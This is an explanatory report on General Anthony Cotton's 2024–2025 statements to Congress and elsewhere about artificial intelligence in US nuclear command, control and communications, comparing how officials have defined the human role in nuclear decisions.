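# General Anthony Cotton's 2024 testimony to Congress and artificial intelligence in US nuclear command

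## What is nuclear command and control, and where could AI enter it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of people, procedures and equipment that warns a government of nuclear attack, connects its leader with advisers and carries the leader's orders to the forces. In the United States that leader is the president, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is the military command at the center of the system. General Anthony Cotton headed STRATCOM when he gave Congress his yearly account of US nuclear forces, at a Senate hearing on February 29, 2024, and a House hearing on March 21. He later became known for the position that artificial intelligence would help people make nuclear decisions but must never make them. Judging that position requires knowing how many smaller decisions come before the president's, who makes them, and how much of the work machines already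 do.

### STRATCOM and its posture statement

STRATCOM's mission is to deter strategic attack on the United States and its allies and to use force when directed. It has about 41,000 personnel and is based at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Its commander draws up the operational and planning requirements for nuclear forces and for NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the command. The Air Force, the Navy and the other services pay for most of the forces. In his written statement to the Senate, Cotton (2024) also listed operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, global strike and missile threat assessment among the command's duties.

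That written statement was a posture statement, the report a commander submits to the armed services committees with the yearly budget request. Congress authorizes and funds the forces STRATCOM relies on, and the report gives members the commander's account of those forces before they question him in a hearing.

Such a report is good evidence of policy, because the officer responsible for the forces states it on the record to the people who fund them. But it does not make law or direct nuclear planning. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, describes how direction for that planning passes from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's senior military adviser, who issues guidance to the commanders. A commander reporting to Congress works within that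 guidance and cannot change it. A sentence about AI in a posture statement therefore shows what the command intended that year, but a later commander, secretary or president could drop the intention without a vote.

### From a possible launch to an order

By some estimates, NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for all of these systems as "always/never". Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one. These two requirements are in tension, which is part of why there are so many steps between a warning and a launch.

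Satellites detect a launch first, using infrared sensors that pick up the rocket's heat within minutes of liftoff, while the engines are still burning. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight. At this stage, equipment has registered an event and software has separated it from the background, but nobody has made a decision.

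Analysts now combine the sensor data with intelligence and check the automated displays by speaking with staff at the sensor sites. They look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. If the data indicate a missile or air attack on North America, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, must then judge whether the sensor information is valid. STRATCOM's commander validates missile warnings for the rest of the world.

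The assessment then reaches the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs through an emergency conference call. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays 2026), describes a series of escalating calls. An initial conference weighs the warning, a missile attack conference coordinates the response as the evidence gets stronger, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The advisers on the line decide only what to present and recommend. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority.

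Planners write most of the president's nuclear options long before a crisis. STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate and vet targets, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimates how vulnerable each one is, and planners match weapons to them. If there is time, the president can ask STRATCOM for a new option.

The president alone makes the nuclear employment decision, the decision to use nuclear weapons. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The Congressional Research Service treats this power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, first codified in 1948. A missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. In the worst case, in which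 the president wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land, some analysts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning and choose. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a formal statement of US nuclear policy, says that the country does not rely on launching under attack and that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation.

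If the president orders a strike, he reportedly picks a plan from the "football", the satchel that a military aide carries near him, and identifies himself with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command center, working with STRATCOM, turns his choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. The officers who handle the order decide whether it is genuine, as do the crews, who check it against sealed codes they already hold. No crew member can act alone. Officers and crews can question whether the order is legal, but not whether it is wise. In the Congressional Research Service's view, doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Once a land-based missile has left its silo, no one can call it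 back or disable it.

### Three kinds of software on that chain

"AI in nuclear command" can mean very different machines. The oldest kind is fixed-rule automation. An engineer writes a test, such as counting a heat source of a certain brightness and movement as a possible missile, and the computer applies it the same way every time. Anyone with access to the code can find out why an alarm went off. This use is well documented and belongs to the first link of the chain. Hays traces it from SAGE, the 1950s air defense network whose computers processed radar data, to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which automatically filtered cluttered radar returns, and then to 1970s satellites that recognized the infrared signature of a missile plume. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that existing warning systems remain semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking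 and human operators interpreting.

In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly, rather than applying a test that a person wrote. The program can then pick up patterns that no engineer thought to specify, but it may be hard to work out why it reached a particular result. The natural place for such a classifier is between detection and assessment. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to merge satellite,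 radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This is evidence of development, experiments and plans, but it does not establish that a learned classifier already contributes to the warnings that reach a president.

A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and generates text itself. It can summarize reports, answer questions about them or set out the arguments for a course of action. It would most likely be used in the conference, where a staff officer might have it summarize incoming reports for the president or compare response options. Hays discusses such uses as possibilities. He suggests that language processing may speed up communication between people and machines, and he imagines decision aids that draw on databases and raw intelligence to anticipate an adversary's response. As of January 2026, he wrote, STRATCOM had begun exploring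 how AI could speed human decisions, but the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3.

Both of the newer kinds would serve as decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or assesses information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. Engineers can run a classifier on past launches and count its errors, but a summary is harder to check because it may leave out an important fact even when every sentence in it is true.

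### What a human in the loop does and does not cover

A "human in the loop" rule means that a system cannot complete a given action unless a person acts first. Its effect depends on which action it covers.

If a rule requires human action only at the launch decision, it could be satisfied without anyone having examined the evidence. A classifier could label a stray signal a missile, a second program could merge it with a faulty radar return, and a language model could summarize the result for the conference without mentioning that one of the two sources was in doubt. The president could then read the summary, pick an option and give the order. Software could also dismiss a real missile as debris, and the president would never hear of it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make either mistake harder to catch.

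People in the middle of the chain have made a difference before. In 1979 a training tape error at NORAD led to a threat assessment conference, one of the early calls in the series that Hays describes, but the alarm never rose to a missile attack conference. A rule that covered only launch would not require any person to take part in a threat assessment conference.

### The US position before the hearings

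The Defense Department had already made a broader commitment by the time Cotton testified. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review states, "In all cases, the United States will maintain a human 'in the loop' for ..."

The word "informing" means that the commitment covers the warning, assessment and conference before the president's choice, as well as the message and crews involved in "executing" it. On a plain reading, a program that reported an attack to the president with no officer judging the data would break the commitment.

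The sentence does not define which actions count as "critical" or specify what the human has to do. It is unclear, for example, whether filtering out false tracks is a critical action. If it is, a person should be involved, although machines have filtered radar returns since the early warning systems of the Cold War. If it is not, the rule does not cover the first step in sorting the evidence. Officials placed the sentence in a passage about unintended escalation, and it does not mention AI. Later in the same review, they listed "advanced decision support technology" among the planned protections for NC3. The department thus meant to add more decision software and keep people in every critical step, but it did not define the boundary between the software's role and theirs.

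The wording has also varied since. U.S. Strategic Command's *Mission Statement* (2026) pledges to keep to "human-in-the-loop" decisions "regarding nuclear employment", which on its face covers the final decision but not what informs it. The 2022 review has no formal successor, and defense officials testified in March 2026 that they would not conduct a new one.

On April 26, 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Don Beyer introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House. Senator Edward Markey introduced the Senate version on May 1 with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The House bill's findings quoted the posture review's sentence and a February 2023 State Department declaration that urged all states to keep human control over the same range of actions.

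The operative part was much narrower than those findings. It would have barred spending federal money on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for the purpose of launching one. The sponsors used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Meaningful human control meant human control over selecting and engaging targets and over the time, location and manner of use. A separate, non-binding "sense of Congress" clause stated that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

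The spending ban would not have covered a warning classifier or a language model that briefs the president, because neither selects or engages targets. The bill would have had more legal force than the posture review, since a funding ban binds the executive branch, but it was narrower because it left out most of what "informing" covers.

The bill never became law. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* entry in the American Institute of Physics' science legislation tracker lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors in the House, and no action there after the bill's introduction. The Senate version went to the Armed Services Committee, which heard Cotton in February 2024. The bill died there on January 3, 2025, the date given in BillTrack50's *S1394* entry.

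## What did Cotton tell Congress in 2024?

Cotton did not mention AI in his written statement for the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on February 29, 2024, and neither he nor any senator mentioned it in the open session, although the autonomous-launch bill was still pending before the committee. It is less clear whether AI came up at the House hearing three weeks later, because the accounts of that hearing are short summaries. His well-known sentence about never letting AI make nuclear decisions comes from a conference speech that October.

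### The written statement to the Senate

Most of Cotton's 24-page statement concerns the missiles, submarines and bombers that the United States is replacing, the warheads they carry and the factories that build them. About two pages cover NC3. They begin by describing how the Pentagon was working with industry, universities and the rest of government to bring "advanced concepts" into NC3 projects. Cotton called this cooperation vital for "safely integrating new technologies into our NC3 architecture" and for finding gaps.

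That line could cover a machine-learning classifier, a new radio or a fiber-optic cable, and the programs he went on to list are much more like the last two. He did not explain what would make an integration safe, who would judge its safety, or which tasks a person would still have to do.

Cotton sorted the programs into three layers. In space, all the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry military communications, were in orbit, and nearly all the terminals connecting command posts to them were in place. He expected the new system to improve missile warning, make conferences among national leaders more secure and better connected, and help relay a president's decision to the forces.

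Two aging aircraft needed successors. The Survivable Airborne Operations Center will replace the E-4B Nightwatch, a flying command center for the president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs. The E-6B Mercury relays emergency action messages to submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. It also serves as a reserve STRATCOM command center that can issue those messages itself and provides a second means of launching the land-based missiles. Its successor, the E-XX, will only relay messages and must be ready by the end of the E-6B's service life in fiscal year 2038. Cotton did not say what would take over the reserve command center's work.

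On the ground, the Air Force and the Navy were updating two networks that carry orders to the forces, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System and Nova, so that the networks would work better together. The Defense Information Systems Agency was paying for a new way for senior leaders to confer in an emergency. The same effort also included a planned link between the B-52 bomber and the new satellites, and thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable for the Sentinel missile program.

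Nearly all of this equipment either connects people who need to confer or carries an order the president has already given. The new satellites, for example, could help a president reach his advisers more reliably. As Cotton described it, none of the equipment analyzes evidence of an attack or recommends a response.

Cotton said the upgrades would have to meet "stringent nuclear, cyber protection, and cryptographic certification requirements", which fit that kind of equipment. Cyber and cryptographic certification concern whether an enemy can break into a system or read and forge its messages. Cotton did not explain what nuclear certification involves or name any test of whether a program had reached the right conclusion about a missile track.

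Other passages in the statement touch on work that AI could do. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM supports improvements in the "discrimination" of air and missile threats, which means telling a real threat from a decoy or debris. Engineers might well use a classifier for that. He also wanted "more predictive" methods of checking the aging stockpile, and in a passage on drones he warned of a "rapidly accelerating technological race" with adversaries. He did not mention machine learning in any of these passages, so reading it into them would credit him with a policy he had not stated. He used the phrase "enhancing Presidential decision space" to describe hypersonic missiles with conventional warheads, which could give a president a way to respond without using nuclear weapons, and not to promise faster analysis.

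Cotton also did not repeat the Pentagon's promise to keep a human "in the loop", which appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. He cited the review twice, once on Chinese and Russian chemical and biological capabilities and once on the industry that maintains US warheads. The promise was still department policy, but a senator could not have learned from Cotton's statement alone what people had to do as new technologies entered NC3.

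### Senator Fischer's question

The open session came closest to discussing AI in a question from Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the strategic forces subcommittee. The exchange is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's stenographic transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2024).

Fischer began by asking Cotton which of the Strategic Posture Commission's 81 recommendations mattered most. The bipartisan panel had issued them the previous October. Cotton wanted a serious look at putting multiple warheads back on land-based missiles, long-range conventional weapons for the bombers, and forces with more capacity and a modular design that would be easier to update.

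She then turned to NC3, which she and Senator Angus King often call the fourth leg of the nuclear triad, alongside land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. "If NC3 fails then the deterrent fails," she said. She asked how STRATCOM was working with the military services and with the Pentagon's acquisition and research offices "to integrate new technologies and new systems into that NC3 architecture".

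Cotton replied that STRATCOM sorted the modernization into "different bins". The first was the equipment already available to the president, which had to be able to "fight through". The second was the midterm, for which he said STRATCOM now worked more closely with the department's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, its research chief, Heidi Shyu, and its chief information officer, John Sherman. The relationship with Shyu's office, he said, had been missing before. Together they had drawn up a plan they could carry out, and the previous summer they had briefed it to the deputy secretary of defense with the services present. The services now had "measured milestones to grade themselves against", which they had lacked before. He added that a lot of work remained.

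Cotton answered the cooperation part of Fischer's question but not the technology part, because he named no new technology. He described commitments to keep the present system working, coordinate the offices that buy and develop its replacement, and hold the services to milestones. He did not list the milestones in public, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of them involved AI. Fischer had also spoken of "near- and long-term goals", but Cotton's answer went only as far as the midterm. She thanked him, and the chairman called on the next senator.

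In a press release the same day, the Office of Senator Deb Fischer (2024) said her questions were about the commission's report and the "urgent need to modernize" NC3, so there is little reason to think she was asking about AI without naming it. King, who spoke next, called NC3 "the glue that holds it all together" and urged Cotton to speed up. Both senators pressed for faster work, and neither asked what safeguards would apply to whatever the Pentagon installed.

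Elizabeth Warren, who had helped introduce the autonomous-launch bill and also sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, spent her questioning time on the Sentinel missile, whose estimated cost had risen from about $95 billion to $132 billion. The word index in the committee's transcript has no entry for "artificial" or "AI".

The open session was only part of what senators heard. Cotton had briefed the strategic forces subcommittee on his NC3 plan earlier that week, and Fischer alluded to this when she asked what he could share "in this setting". The full committee received a classified briefing after the hearing. Cotton also had reason to be guarded in public. King remarked that Moscow and Beijing were undoubtedly watching live, and he asked the general to repeat for their benefit that his forces were ready to fight. The contents of the two briefings are not public, and AI may have come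 up in either. The open record therefore shows only that Cotton told senators nothing about AI in public that week.

### The House hearing

On March 21 Cotton appeared before the House Armed Services Committee's strategic forces subcommittee with General Stephen Whiting of Space Command, who had also testified with him in the Senate; General Gregory Guillot of NORAD and Northern Command; and John Plumb, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy. *Statement of Dr. John F. Plumb* (2024) gave the subject as the department's "nuclear, space, and missile defense". The official video, Air Force Global Strike Command's *House Subcommittee Hears Testimony From Defense Leaders* (2024), lasts 44 minutes and 23 seconds. The chairman, Doug Lamborn, and the senior Democrat, Seth Moulton, submitted their opening statements in writing to save time, and a classified session followed.

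The fullest account is the Space Foundation's *House Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2024), a summary by a nonprofit that promotes the space industry. In it, Cotton repeats the case he had made to the Senate that the United States faces two nuclear peers, that its older systems still deter them, and that it must modernize to keep pace. Plumb and Whiting give all the answers in the summary, which concern commercial space companies, satellite launches, the electromagnetic spectrum and how to deter two adversaries at once. The summary includes no questions to Cotton and does not mention AI.

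However, a space organization could easily have left a question about nuclear command out of its summary. *Nuclear Modernization Needed Amid Threats From Russia, China & Other Adversaries*, from the trade site ExecutiveGov, adds that Cotton told the subcommittee that modernization covered NC3 as well as the weapons and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver them. This matches what he had told the Senate. Lopez's Pentagon news story, *To Meet Security Challenges, DOD Makes Investments in Strategic Forces*, doesn't help on this point, since it opens with Plumb's remarks on the budget.

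Cotton's written House statement and the House transcript would settle the matter, but searches found neither. The list of speeches and transcripts on U.S. Strategic Command's website includes the House hearings on the fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026 budgets but not this one, on fiscal 2025. Commanders often give both committees much the same text, so the House statement probably resembled the Senate one. That is a guess based on usual practice, and even one added paragraph on AI would make it wrong.

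There is no evidence so far that Cotton discussed AI in public before the House, and only weak evidence that he did not. Citing the hearing for either claim would require first checking the statement and the video.

### Questions for the record

Members of Congress can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing. The committee prints these questions for the record, with the answers, in the same volume as the transcript. A member who ran out of time at the hearing can use a written question to raise a technical subject, such as software in the warning system, and the commander's staff has time to choose exact words for the answer.

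Members and witnesses deferred at least three such questions during the two hearings, none about AI. In the Senate, Tim Kaine asked Whiting for policies that would help the military work with commercial space companies, and Whiting deferred a question from Mazie Hirono about a missile defense plan for Hawaii. In the House, Salud Carbajal submitted a question about responsible behavior in space. Members may have sent other questions later, including to Cotton.

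Those would be in the printed volumes of the two hearings, which searches also did not find. Such volumes can take a long time to appear. The same House subcommittee held a hearing on space programs on May 1, 2024, and the government did not publish that volume, the House Armed Services Committee's *Hearing on National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025* (2026), until 2026. If Cotton did write to Congress about AI in 2024, he most likely did so in his answers to these questions.

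### When Cotton made his AI remarks

Cotton spoke about AI that October at the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System Conference, a meeting on intelligence technology. He said AI would improve decision-making, "but we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. Breaking Defense (2024) also reported that month that he gave the speech at the conference.

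The sentence appears in neither Cotton's written Senate statement nor the open Senate transcript, so it is a mistake to attribute it to his February 29 testimony. His March 21 testimony can't be ruled out until the House documents are examined, but both news reports support the October date and nothing supports an earlier one. None of these documents shows a later writer misattributing the sentence.

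The dates around the testimony are easy to confuse. U.S. Strategic Command (2024) posted a transcript of the Senate hearing under the date March 1, a day after the hearing. The cover of the committee's transcript gives the budget year as fiscal 2024, while its first page gives the correct year, fiscal 2025. A year later, Cotton submitted another statement to the Senate, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), dated March 26, 2025. "Cotton's March testimony" could therefore mean the House hearing, the Senate hearing under its posting date, or the following year's statement.

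In February, Cotton described NC3 modernization to senators without mentioning AI or machine learning. In October, Breaking Defense reported, he included both in that modernization. He made the October remark at a conference, where no member of Congress could ask him which decisions he meant, and this limits what it can prove about policy.

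## What did Cotton and other officials say afterwards?

Cotton told reporters what he wanted from AI in August 2024, two months before the October speech. He later described its uses to a technology conference, a think tank audience and, in March 2025, the Senate. The list of uses grew from sorting intelligence to helping prepare options for the president, and he described the part reserved for people differently nearly every time. He made his broadest promise, also the first he is known to have made to Congress, in writing that March.

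### August 2024: intelligence data and *WarGames*

Cotton met reporters on August 13, 2024, on the sidelines of STRATCOM's annual deterrence conference. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said AI and machine learning could help people analyze large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data, such as satellite images. He said AI could also manage the "incredible data" that command-and-control systems produce, so that military and civilian leaders could use it better in their decisions.

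Cotton illustrated what he did not want with *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response) controls US nuclear weapons. Anyone who came to STRATCOM "will not see a WOPR there", he said. The comparison rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but it does not address the danger of a machine misleading the people who decide whether to launch. In the film, before WOPR tries to launch anything, it runs a simulated Soviet attack that officers mistake for a real one. The officers still have the power to decide at that point, and they nearly act on the false information.

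He said he hoped China and Russia also understood that no one should want a WOPR deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, or "even conventional weapons", without humans in the loop. He reasoned that people might not understand what the machine's decision would do in a conflict. He did not extend the principle to conventional weapons in any later statement.

The newspaper opened its story by saying that US strategic forces "prohibit" the use of AI to authorize nuclear operations. But in the remarks it quotes, Cotton described his headquarters and gave his own view without citing any regulation. The briefing is good evidence of his view but weak evidence of a written ban.

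### October 2024: faster information, and a warning about it

In his October speech to the intelligence-systems conference in Omaha, Cotton suggested that AI could also automate data collection and speed up sharing with allies, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He argued that growing threats, cybersecurity worries and more sensor data than people could handle made AI necessary. "Advanced systems can inform us faster and more efficiently," he said, and this could give leaders more "decision space", meaning time and room to choose.

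In the speech, Cotton reserved only the decisions for people, calling for "a human decision in the loop". The promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is broader because it also covers the critical steps that inform the president. Cotton's wording would allow a president to act on a warning that no officer had checked, though nothing in the speech suggests he wanted that.

Cotton said people should stay involved because this would "maximize the adoption of these capabilities and maintain our edge over our adversaries". He was presenting human control as a way to help STRATCOM adopt more AI, rather than as a limit on how much it should adopt.

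Cotton did name some risks, saying that researchers needed to study the "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behavior, and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. A cascade could start when one program's mistake becomes the next program's input. Indirect integration is harder to spot, because it can happen without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command. For example, an intelligence office might adopt a tool to summarize reports, and one of those summaries might later reach the officers who advise the president. This was Cotton's most searching comment on AI in these statements, and it bears directly on the gap in his own formula. However, he did not say that STRATCOM would hold back any system until the research was done.

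Much of this was still a plan. STRATCOM had to combine its data as a "communal asset" before it could add AI to NC3, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). Cotton said the command had "a long way to go" and was "hindered by disparate data formats and lengthy timelines". A classifier or language model that draws on several sources needs records it can read and compare, so the problem he described would have held back most of the uses he proposed.

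### November 2024: options in minutes

On November 19, Cotton spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS's full transcript, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), is the best source for his views because it includes the questions and his unedited answers. Kari Bingen, who directs the center's aerospace program, asked how he would balance AI with human decision-making in the nuclear mission.

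Cotton began by complaining that people had misread the October speech. He recalled that some had taken him to want AI to make the nuclear decision, and said "that's absolutely not what I said". The published quotations from October support his account.

He then said STRATCOM was losing "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" because its staff could not get through it all. If the command could not use AI for planning and efficiency, he said, it might as well move into a building with rotary phones. He wanted AI to help with intelligence products and with knowing the status of his own forces. Both are support tasks, and an officer can check at least the second against unit reports.

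In his next example, the president tells the commander what he wants done. Today, Cotton said, the commander might answer that STRATCOM will need a couple of hours to work out how to do it. Cotton would much rather ask for "a couple of minutes" and then return with a set of options.

Decision support could matter most here, because the president chooses among the options in front of him, and whoever or whatever prepares them influences the result. Cotton said he was talking about planning and "not decision-making", and that he did not mean having a machine "present forces" to the president. In his account, an officer would still bring the options. He did not explain how much of the drafting the software would do. It might only look up which bombers are available, or it might match weapons to targets and rank the plans. He said the data would be "validated", but not who would validate it or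 how the staff would check a finished option in a couple of minutes.

If software does the gathering, planners can spend the remaining hours testing the options, and the president gets longer to think. But if STRATCOM uses the time saved to promise an answer within minutes, as in Cotton's example, planners lose the time they would have spent checking.

Bingen also asked how STRATCOM would apply the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, including legal, ethical and testing requirements. Cotton said the command was "in line with that". He believed he was one of the first combatant commanders, the officers who run the military's main operational commands, to write an authoritative document on the "do's and don'ts" of AI for his command. The document could answer many of the questions his speeches left open, but he did not tell the audience what it allowed or forbade.

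### What Biden and Xi agreed

Three days before Cotton spoke at CSIS, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru. According to the White House readout quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), both leaders saw a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The November agreement was a real change in China's position. China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at talks with the United States in Geneva in May, The Washington Times reported. Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the White House National Security Council, said in June that Beijing had turned down the US position that autonomous systems should be kept away from "any decision to launch" a nuclear weapon.

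However, the two leaders agreed on something narrower than what Chhabra had described. Keeping autonomous systems away from "any decision to launch" could rule out software that feeds into the decision. Human control over "the decision to use" covers only the choice itself, so a leader who acted on a machine's unchecked warning could still claim to have kept human control. The quoted words also do not define control or give either country a way to verify the other's compliance.

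The agreement is also not legally binding, because a readout is a government's summary of a meeting, not a treaty. Either country could go back on it, though with some political damage to itself.

The Biden administration had also just sent Congress an unclassified report on its nuclear employment guidance, the president's direction on planning for nuclear use. After Cotton's talk, Heather Williams, who directs the nuclear program at CSIS, told the audience that both the guidance and the Biden–Xi statement reaffirmed the importance of a human in the loop. She said this applied to NC3 as well as to the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is broader than the words quoted from the readout, which is the better guide to what the two leaders agreed.

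### March 2025: AI enters the posture statement

Cotton's written statement to the Senate strategic forces subcommittee on March 26, 2025, included a one-page section titled "NC3 Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Capabilities". The section is the clearest account of AI policy in his known testimony. A year earlier, he had written only of "new technologies".

The first use Cotton gave for AI was network defense. STRATCOM was leading the Pentagon's work on detecting intruders in NC3 networks, and he wrote that the networks' long-term viability depended partly on "tailored incorporation" of AI for "improved situational awareness and timely response". Elsewhere in the statement, "situational awareness" refers to what radars, satellites and intelligence provide, alongside warning of an attack. Here the phrase follows a passage on break-ins and denial of service, so it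 probably means knowing what is happening on the command's own networks. Using AI this way is less likely to cause a false missile warning than using it to classify missile tracks, but a program that wrongly cut off part of a network could still delay a message.

The second use is much wider. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making", but he did not say whose decisions he meant. They could be a network technician's, a planner's or the president's. The statement divides NC3 into three functions, Detect, Decide and Direct, which correspond to warning, deliberation and sending orders. Cotton could easily have used these functions to say where AI could and could not be used, but he did not.

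He also indicated that the work was at an early stage. STRATCOM needed both data scientists who knew AI and advanced computing platforms that could handle several levels of classification. New digital engineering tools, he said, might help "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture".

Cotton went further on the human role than he had in any of his 2024 remarks. He said AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He then repeated word for word the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. On paper, this closed the gap left by the October formula, because someone must now also take part in the critical steps before the decision. It also carried a promise made under Biden into the Trump administration. Neither Cotton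 nor the review defined "critical", and Cotton did not mention the risks of cascading errors and indirect integration raised in October.

In 2024 Cotton told the Senate that conventional hypersonic missiles would enhance "Presidential decision space", meaning the president's room to choose. In his 2025 statement he listed expanding that space as one of the purposes of NC3 modernization. He did not say there that AI would do this, but he had made the connection the previous October.

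Neither Cotton nor the senators mentioned AI in the public session transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2025). Fischer, by then the subcommittee's chairman, said in her opening remarks that she was eager for an update on the NC3 roadmap, but the questions were instead about bombers, a nuclear-armed cruise missile, the proposed Golden Dome missile shield and the radio spectrum. A classified session followed.

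One exchange was relevant to the AI plans, although neither man mentioned AI. King asked whether STRATCOM was under a hiring freeze, and Cotton said it was, but that he could seek waivers because of the command's mission. The freeze was relevant because Cotton's written statement for the same hearing asked for data scientists.

### Cotton's successor

Richard Correll, Cotton's former deputy, took over STRATCOM in December 2025. Before his confirmation, the Senate committee asked him in writing whether the president should be the only person able to authorize or end the use of US nuclear weapons. Correll answered "Yes" in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*. His answer rules out giving that authority to a machine or to anyone else, but it does not address who or what may inform the president.

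Correll, by then a full admiral, gave his first posture testimony as commander to the House Armed Services Committee on March 17, 2026. The other witnesses were Generals Whiting and Guillot and two assistant secretaries, Marc Berkowitz for space policy and Robert Kadlec for nuclear deterrence, according to *Combatant Commanders, Civilian Leaders Testify On Fiscal Year 2027 Strategic Forces* (2026), published by the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The full Senate Armed Services Committee took up STRATCOM's posture on March 26, according to its transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026).

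At the House hearing, Correll said that AI, autonomous weapons, quantum communications and sensors were changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). He was describing threats facing the United States, and the remark does not show whether he would keep, narrow or drop the promise Cotton had made in writing a year earlier.

GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reported other, more specific remarks that Cotton made as commander. He said AI would not replace humans for "key decisions" but would help improve them. The report describes software that flags signs of change long before a human analyst could spot them, which would give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. It also describes decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions to suit leaders' objectives. This modeling is close to what Cotton meant when he spoke of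 options in minutes.

"Key decisions" is less specific than the wording Cotton sent to the Senate. It could cover only the president's choice, or also an officer's judgment that a warning is valid. STRATCOM's 2026 mission statement is ambiguous in much the same way, but neither is evidence that the policy has changed.

### The statements side by side

| Date | Speaker | Permitted use of AI | Reserved human role |
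|---|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2024 | Cotton, to reporters | Analyzing intelligence data; managing command-and-control data | Decisions to use nuclear or conventional weapons |
| October 2024 | Cotton, conference speech | Informing leaders faster; collecting and sharing data | "A human decision in the loop" |
| November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi | None named in the quoted words | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
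| November 19, 2024 | Cotton, at CSIS | Processing intelligence; tracking forces; helping planners prepare options | Decision-making; presenting forces to the president |
| March 26, 2025 | Cotton, written Senate statement | Protecting networks; speeding up human decisions | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions |
| March 17, 2026 | Correll, House testimony | None named in the reported remark on AI and war | None named in that remark |
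| After taking command in December 2025 | Correll, reported by GovCIO | Flagging changes for analysts; decision support; wargaming | "Key decisions" |

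## Does a human decision at the end answer the objections?

Leaving the final decision to a human addresses the fear that a machine will launch nuclear weapons on its own, but it does much less about the risk that faulty software will mislead that person. There is still a serious case for AI decision support, because officers in the warning chain have more data than they can read and only minutes to read it.

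### Reactions to the October speech

Journalists reacted to Cotton's October 2024 conference speech rather than to his testimony. Futurism (2024), a technology news site, called his plans "an alarming sign" that AI hype had reached the highest ranks of the military. It acknowledged that he had not offered to give AI the nuclear codes but complained that he was "pointedly vague" about AI's role. The complaint was fair, since in the remarks Futurism quoted, Cotton did not specify which systems would use AI or who would check the output.

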